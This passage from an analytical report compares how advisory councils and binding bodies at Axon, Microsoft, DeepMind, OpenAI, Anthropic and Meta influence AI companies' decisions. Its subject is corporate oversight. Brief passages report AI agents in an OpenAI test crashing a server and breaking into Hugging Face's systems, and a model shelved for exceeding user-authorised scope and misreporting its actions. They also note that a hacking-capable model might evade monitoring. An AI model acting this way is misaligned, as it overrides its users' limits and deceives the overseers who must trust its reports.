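Axon set up the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council the same year. Its members are community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year. Seeing a product early gives members a better chance of changing its design, but Axon can launch other products without consulting them. The council published a report on its work in 2023 and was still active in 2024, by which time Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

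### Committees inside Microsoft and DeepMind

Microsoft founded its Aether Committee in 2017. Its members are employees from research, engineering, law and other departments who advise the company's senior leaders. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who helped lead it, said in 2018 that its advice had cost the company significant sales. The committee's most lasting achievement is probably the criteria for sensitive uses that Microsoft still applies. In 2019 the company created an Office of Responsible AI to manage reviews of those uses, so part of Aether's work became a routine step in approving projects.

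DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also had an internal review committee. Staff from several fields met every two weeks to examine research projects and collaborations. The committee reviewed AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists badly wanted the predictions, but DeepMind had to consider whether they might help someone make a toxin or a dangerous virus.

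DeepMind said in 2022 that it had consulted more than 30 outside experts in biology, biosecurity, ethics and other fields. According to the company, they persuaded it that AlphaFold would not make causing harm much easier, because many practical obstacles remained. Many of the experts argued for free access, and they also stressed that users needed to know how reliable each prediction was. In July 2021 DeepMind published the code and a free database with confidence scores for each prediction.

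No rule covered the release of AlphaFold, and DeepMind's review committee helped to shape it. But DeepMind was already inclined to share AlphaFold, so the case is weak evidence of what would have happened if the committee had opposed a release that the company wanted. DeepMind kept the committee and later renamed it the Responsibility and Safety Council.

The longevity of these two committees doesn't prove they were effective, because a committee of employees that never opposed anything expensive could also last a long time.

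### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced an outside council on 14 October 2025 to advise it on how ChatGPT affects people's emotions and mental health. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, it had eight members at launch, mostly researchers in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. By June 2026 the company's page listed six. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings between the members and the teams they advise, and said it would remain responsible for its decisions.

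Some advice clearly influenced the product. Before the council was formally created, OpenAI asked several of its future members which parental controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress. Their comments changed the tone of the messages. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026), the company also credits council members with helping with a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

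OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced "Adult Mode", which would have let ChatGPT write erotica, on X hours after the company introduced its council of wellbeing advisors. The council's members unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI's age-detection system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would let in about 12 million of them.

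OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to launch the feature. But it postponed the launch in early March and shelved the feature indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the advisers some of the credit, but heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. OpenAI eventually did what the council had advised, though perhaps because of pressure from investors and staff.

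### The mathematicians' advisory group

In September 2026 OpenAI had to decide how to publish the results of a model that had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems, a question its safety frameworks did not cover. The company had begun training the model on 28 August. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the pace surprised even the company's mathematicians.

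OpenAI approached several outside mathematicians about forming an advisory board. With its agreement, they instead set up an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members take no pay, publish their recommendations and offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. Martin Hairer, a member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) that the members signed nothing limiting what they may say in public, apart from keeping confidences.

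AGMAI, an advisory group to OpenAI, asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies, although OpenAI had given no details of the mathematical results. The group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026) on 29 September, eight days after OpenAI announced the group. OpenAI released 722 papers a week later. Because the advice was public, anyone could compare it with what the company did.

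| What AGMAI asked AI companies to do | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use | It refused |
| Put the papers in a repository that no AI company controls | It used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives that the community would host |
| Publish a summary of the model's reasoning for every result | It published summaries for 10 results |
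| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | It disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems |
| Provide computer-checkable proofs as far as possible | It provided them for some of the results |

OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that it had drawn on the group's advice, and it promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases. It defended the testing by saying that evaluating its internal models would help it develop tools for science, as reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

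The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the group while ignoring its central request. Hairer had written beforehand that AI companies could ignore the group and would try to use its statements for publicity, but that mathematicians could hardly complain about bad practice if they refused to explain how to do better. Jerome Buzzi, a mathematician who commented on Hairer's post, objected that a company that cared about academic standards could easily have hired people who knew them.

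OpenAI took advice on how to publish but refused advice on whether to do the work at all. It had at first treated the well-being council similarly, accepting comments on parental controls while continuing with Adult Mode. Axon's promise on face recognition shows that a company will sometimes give up a product on advice, but advisers probably have the most influence when the company gives up little by following them.

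### Why advice failed

A lack of power explains some of these cases. The well-being council had a clear view on a specific product, and a veto would have settled the matter in January. At Axon, a veto would have stopped the small trial but not the plan for schools, which the company never submitted to the board. If Friedman is right about the operating principles, Axon broke a written duty to consult the board, so the board needed a way to enforce that duty as much as it needed the power to decide cases.

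Candelon and colleagues would give the head of a review board a veto over every AI project. They suggest that a senior executive, ideally the chief risk officer, chair the board. This executive would hear about plans early but might find it hard to oppose the chief executive. Candelon and colleagues also want the board to publish its recommendations and report whether the company followed them. Publication is much easier for a company to accept than a veto, and AGMAI began publishing its advice without any authority inside OpenAI.

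The choice of members explains what happened to Google's council better than it explains the other cases. OpenAI picked its own well-being advisers, and they still unanimously opposed the company. Advisers do not necessarily side with the company that chose them, at least when it asks them about their own field.

The speed of AI development was not the main cause of any of these failures. Google's employees objected to particular people, Axon rushed out a plan after a school shooting, and the dispute over Adult Mode was about whether OpenAI should sell something it could already build. Speed would matter more for decisions about releasing a new top model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might have reached its Critical threshold. A board that meets twice a year at regular intervals has about a 15% chance of meeting within a given 27-day period, and one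 that meets four times a year has about a 30% chance. DeepMind's committee, which met every two weeks, would have met at least once.

Raicu's complaint about four meetings a year is reasonable, but advisers can work much faster. AGMAI consulted hundreds of people and published detailed advice in just over a week. But the advice came too late to influence whether OpenAI attempted the problems, because the model had already solved many of them when the company sought help.

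### Resignation and quiet influence

Defenders of advisory boards can argue that a public resignation is a check on a company. Axon abandoned its drone plan within days of announcing it, and the departure of nine respected experts made the plan much harder to defend. A company that fears such a departure may also listen more carefully to its board. But the plan had attracted plenty of other criticism, so it is hard to know how much the resignations influenced the decision.

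Members can resign only once, so threatening to resign is of little use in a dispute over a minor feature. To make the threat in time, they also have to know what the company is planning. Axon's members learned of the announcement early enough to plead with the company, but another company might tell its board nothing. When Axon's members resigned, the public lost people who could see what the company was developing and warn about it. OpenAI's well-being advisers kept working with the company after it dismissed their objection to Adult Mode, and they helped it with the trusted contact feature.

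Resignations make news, but a board that persuades engineers to drop an idea early may leave no public trace. The known cases therefore probably make advisory boards look less effective than they are. But most accounts of quiet successes come from the companies, which have an interest in describing their boards as influential. Axon's board partly avoided this problem by publishing its recommendation on face recognition, which anyone could compare with the cameras Axon later sold. Microsoft could provide similar evidence without naming customers by reporting each year how many uses its reviewers opposed and how often executives overruled them.

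## What bodies with binding power have done

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each have a body with some binding power. OpenAI's can stop a model release. Anthropic's elects some of the company's directors, and certain risk reports need its approval. Meta's can order the company to restore or remove a post. Only Meta's publishes its decisions, so outsiders have to piece together what the other two have done from company policies, court testimony and news reports.

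### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of senior staff from several departments. Before a release, it receives a report on what the model can do. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, the group also receives a report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. It can then recommend the release, ask for more tests or propose conditions. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI expects the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

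The group sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee. Leadership can reject the recommendation and accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A member who often opposed launches might not get a second term. The group's main advantage is that its members help run the company, so they probably hear about problems early.

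The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review leadership's decisions, and the 2025 framework lets the board reverse them. The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions.

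According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the company's Safety and Security Committee is now a committee of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and can require new safeguards or halt a release. When the company's own directors make safety and security decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

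Suppose the advisory group recommends against a launch and the chief executive goes ahead anyway. The committee could stop the launch, but the framework doesn't require anyone to tell it that leadership has rejected the group's advice. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for.

### Two delays and a shelved model

The committee has used its power at least twice. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. On many other occasions, he said, its requests for more information before a final review had ended up delaying a model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

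This is the best public evidence that a body with binding power has held back an AI model. But Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when the committee used its powers or why. A two-day delay for a missing document would mean much less than a two-month delay over a model the committee considered unsafe. OpenAI also had an interest in showing the court that its nonprofit was really in charge.

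Informal delays may matter as much as formal ones. If a launch needs a committee's approval, a member can postpone it by asking for another test, without calling a vote or accusing anyone of recklessness.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the next month. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had fallen short on safety. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope that users had authorised and one of how it reported the actions it had taken.

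No capability threshold settled this case. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum standard for honesty, although it lists a lack of deception among the evidence that could show a model is safe to deploy. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale less than four weeks earlier, so the company could compare the new model with a recent one. Refusing to release a model that behaves worse than its predecessor is a sensible rule, and easier to apply than deciding how much deception is acceptable. But it would be a poor rule if the predecessor had also been unsafe.

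It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, and Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traced it to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated, though the committee could also have required the delay. The public facts are consistent with the executives agreeing with the researchers' objections, in which case nobody needed binding power. They are also consistent with the committee overruling executives who wanted to launch, which would be the most important use of a veto in the industry so far.

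The decision stopped a planned OpenAI launch, but perhaps only briefly, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted at the time.

### What the committee gets to know

The July attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of one of OpenAI's tests, raises the question of what the committee had heard beforehand. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had by 27 June linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. After the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

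Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. If it didn't, its authority didn't help during the days when stopping the tests would have prevented the attack. Outsiders also can't tell whether restarting a test requires the committee's approval, because OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a safety and security decision. After the attack, the company assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

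The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff. They therefore depend heavily on the company whose decisions they review. At the time, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the company's board. Two directors who had joined both boards in July run companies that are major OpenAI customers. The agreement with the attorneys general required a second nonprofit-only director by late October.

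On 9 September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. If Christiano has no seat on the company's board, the appointment meets that requirement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano doubted that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Somebody who writes this on joining is unlikely to be a token appointment. Christiano can also ask technical questions that most directors wouldn't think of, but one expert can't replace a staff that reads test results every day.

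The reported break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team at the end of July is disputed. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the team's work was moving to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cybersecurity risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

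OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and pointed to its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both OpenAI and the newspaper describe specialists in charge of separate risks, so they disagree more about whether the team still exists than about who does the work.

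Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI had the team send its reports to the Safety Advisory Group. If specialists now report separately, each may know their own subject better, but somebody still has to notice dangers that span more than one subject. The 2025 framework gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can also work alone for long periods. Such a model might break through OpenAI's monitoring, and the company could then no longer track any other risk. A cybersecurity specialist might see only half of that problem. Jain could combine the specialists' findings, and this may work well, but one executive would then decide much of what the advisory group and the committee hear.

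The other dispute concerns three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In October the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company had dismissed them for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

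The researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI holds secrets that criminals and foreign governments would like to steal, so it needs rules about what employees share, even with a trusted evaluator. Outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was fair without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share. But even fair dismissals can frighten other employees into saying less. METR had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and its findings give directors information about the company that doesn't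 come through management. If employees become nervous about talking to METR, the committee may lose one of its few independent sources.

A safer design would let employees take a concern straight to the committee. OpenAI's framework allows any employee to report a suspected violation and to request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits. The framework doesn't guarantee that these reports will reach the committee. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. Anthropic also guarantees that a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer will go to at least one board member.

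### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has a slower but potentially greater power than OpenAI's committee. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect company directors, and Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust's share of board seats would grow to a majority over time. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The directors they have appointed include Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

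A trust that elects most of a company's directors can influence nearly everything the company does, because the board can replace the chief executive. But electing directors is a clumsy way to stop one model. The trustees would have to find directors who shared their concerns, and those directors would then have to vote to stop the model themselves, perhaps months later.

The safety policy gives the trust some more direct powers. Since version 3.0, in February 2026, both the board and the trust have had to approve the risk report when a decision to proceed relies heavily on marginal risk. The trust can therefore veto the argument a company is most likely to make when its safeguards fall short and its competitors are moving ahead.

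Whether the veto applies depends on how executives justify their decision. If they conclude that the absolute risk is low, the trust learns of the decision afterwards. A chief executive who wanted to avoid a vote would therefore have a reason to call the absolute risk low. The policy discourages this by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge significant absolute risks, and outside reviewers might notice if the conclusion was self-serving.

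The approval requirement also covers only the periodic risk reports. The policy doesn't mention the trust's approval for the separate analysis of a much more capable model released between reports. The trust could therefore have no vote on the new model that worries it most, even though it votes on a report about several older ones.

Version 3.2, from April 2026, addressed the trust's dependence on the company for information. Anthropic promised the trust regular briefings, let it request an outside review of a risk report, and gave it the power to approve the reviewers. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its staff cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. The trust can also call for the review to be private, which might help if trustees want frank advice on confidential material.

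Timing weakens this power somewhat. Outside reviewers may get the report a week after the board and the trust do, and they have 30 days to comment, so they may finish 37 days after the trustees got it. If the trustees vote before then, they won't have the reviewers' advice. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review first, but hasn't yet committed to it.

There is no public case of the trust rejecting a risk report or forcing an outside review. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and the trust did not prevent it. The board didn't need the trust's consent, so the trustees may have agreed with the change or objected and been overruled.

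Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press described as the biggest initial public offering ever. In 2023 Anthropic explained that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision still applies, the listing could both protect the trust and put it at risk. Scattered public investors are hard to organise into a supermajority, but many of them bought their shares for profit and may object to trustees who block a lucrative model. How well the trust is protected depends on how many votes the founders and large early investors still hold.

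The trust's powers over risk reports are easier to remove, because they depend on the safety policy, which the board can amend. Trustees who elect most of the directors would have a good chance of preventing such a change. If they lost the power to elect directors, the board could remove their other powers whenever it wanted.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, has by far the longest public record. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, committing $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't simply stop the payments when it dislikes a decision, but the board eventually needs more money from Meta.

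Meta has to carry out the board's decision about a particular post unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which the company has to answer but may reject. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened political opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

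Meta's Oversight Board hears only a tiny share of the appeals it gets. According to its annual report for 2023, users submitted nearly 400,000 appeals that year and the board issued just over 50 decisions. It overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of those cases, compared with 75% in 2022.

These figures don't mean that Meta is wrong 90% of the time, because the board picks cases that look difficult or important. In many of the 2023 cases, Meta had already looked at the post again and admitted a mistake because the board drew its attention to it. Those reversals are some of the clearest evidence that a binding body influences a company before the body rules.

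The board can take up to 90 days to decide an ordinary case and up to 30 to decide an urgent one. In December 2023 it decided two urgent cases about the war between Israel and Hamas 12 days after announcing them. It can evidently work quickly, but it has to choose which cases to expedite.

Meta's record on the board's recommendations is better than the Cambodian case suggests. In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations and had consistently followed its binding decisions. But counting recommendations gives a small change in wording the same weight as an expensive reform. A body that can overrule individual decisions may also still have no say in the policies that determine thousands of them, and Meta made some of its largest changes without the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened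 its rules on hateful conduct. Three months later the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its regular procedure. Axon had likewise announced its plan for drones in schools without consulting its advisers.

### How far the three compare

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
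| **Appointment** | Members come from the nonprofit's board, which overlaps heavily with the company's | Trustees choose their successors | Meta helped choose the first members, and the board now selects new ones |
| **Information** | It can demand reports from executives but has no known staff of its own | It gets briefings and risk reports and can request an outside review | It gets appeals from users, answers from Meta and public comments, and has its own staff |
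| **Veto** | It can halt a model release | It can reject a risk report that leans on marginal risk | It can reverse a decision about a post |
| **Speed** | No public deadline | No public deadline for a vote | Up to 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases |
| **Published reasons** | None for the two known delays | None, though Anthropic publishes the risk reports | Written decisions, with more detail in full cases |

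OpenAI's committee has the most useful veto for stopping a dangerous model, and Anthropic's trust has the most independent members, at least on paper. Meta's board explains its decisions better than either, partly because they are easier to explain. Anyone can look at a post and judge it, but the evidence about a new model may include trade secrets or instructions for a cyberattack.

Moderating posts differs from releasing models in other ways too. Meta can restore a post after 90 days, and although the delay may hurt its author, the harm usually goes no further. A company can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't undo a cyberattack the model assisted or recall weapon instructions it gave out. The Oversight Board also has many similar cases, so it can build precedents and outsiders can calculate how often it disagrees with Meta. A company releases only a few major models a year,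 and if a safety committee approves all of them, nobody can work out its error rate.

People affected by a moderation decision can also bring it to the Oversight Board themselves. The public would not know that OpenAI was about to release a model with a hidden flaw, so only the company could bring that case to the committee. An appeals board like Meta's might therefore suit acceptable-use policies better than model releases. For example, a customer could appeal an AI company's decision to close their account, and the board's rulings would show how the company applies its rules.

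### When a veto goes unused

A body that has never publicly blocked anything may be doing nothing, or it may be so effective that nobody brings it an unsafe model. Counting vetoes is a poor way to tell which. Suppose one in ten of the models that engineers want to release is unsafe, and a good committee would reject every unsafe model it saw. If it saw all the proposals, the chance of no vetoes in 20 of them would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. But if staff know that the committee is strict and drop most of the unsafe models themselves, perhaps only one in 100 of those it sees is unsafe, and the chance rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%. A committee that approves everything would never veto any. A record of no vetoes is therefore strong evidence that a committee is not a good one that sees every proposal, but very weak evidence that it is not a good one whose staff anticipate its objections.

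Drastic use of power doesn't prove that a body is effective either. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal lost their seats. The board had clear legal authority, but it hadn't persuaded the people whose cooperation it needed. By comparison, two delays that nobody resisted are fairly encouraging, though executives have little reason to resist a delay that does them no harm.

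What happened before each approval would be better evidence. The committee probably had some influence if the company added a safeguard after the committee's first meeting on a model, and probably had none if the committee received its papers the evening before an announced launch. Outsiders would also learn a lot from cases where the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership disagreed, and from whether the directors heard about warnings, such as the one on 27 June, before or after the damage.

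Most of this would be safe to publish after a few months. OpenAI could disclose how many releases the committee reviewed in a year, how often it asked for changes, how many days each delay lasted and how often leadership rejected the advisory group's advice, without describing any vulnerabilities. Anthropic could do the same for requests for outside review and votes on marginal risk. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI's first annual report on its mission to include the committee's interventions and resources. Christiano thinks the rest of the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Kolter's two delays might pass that test, but OpenAI would first have to disclose which models the committee held back and what changed before it approved their release.
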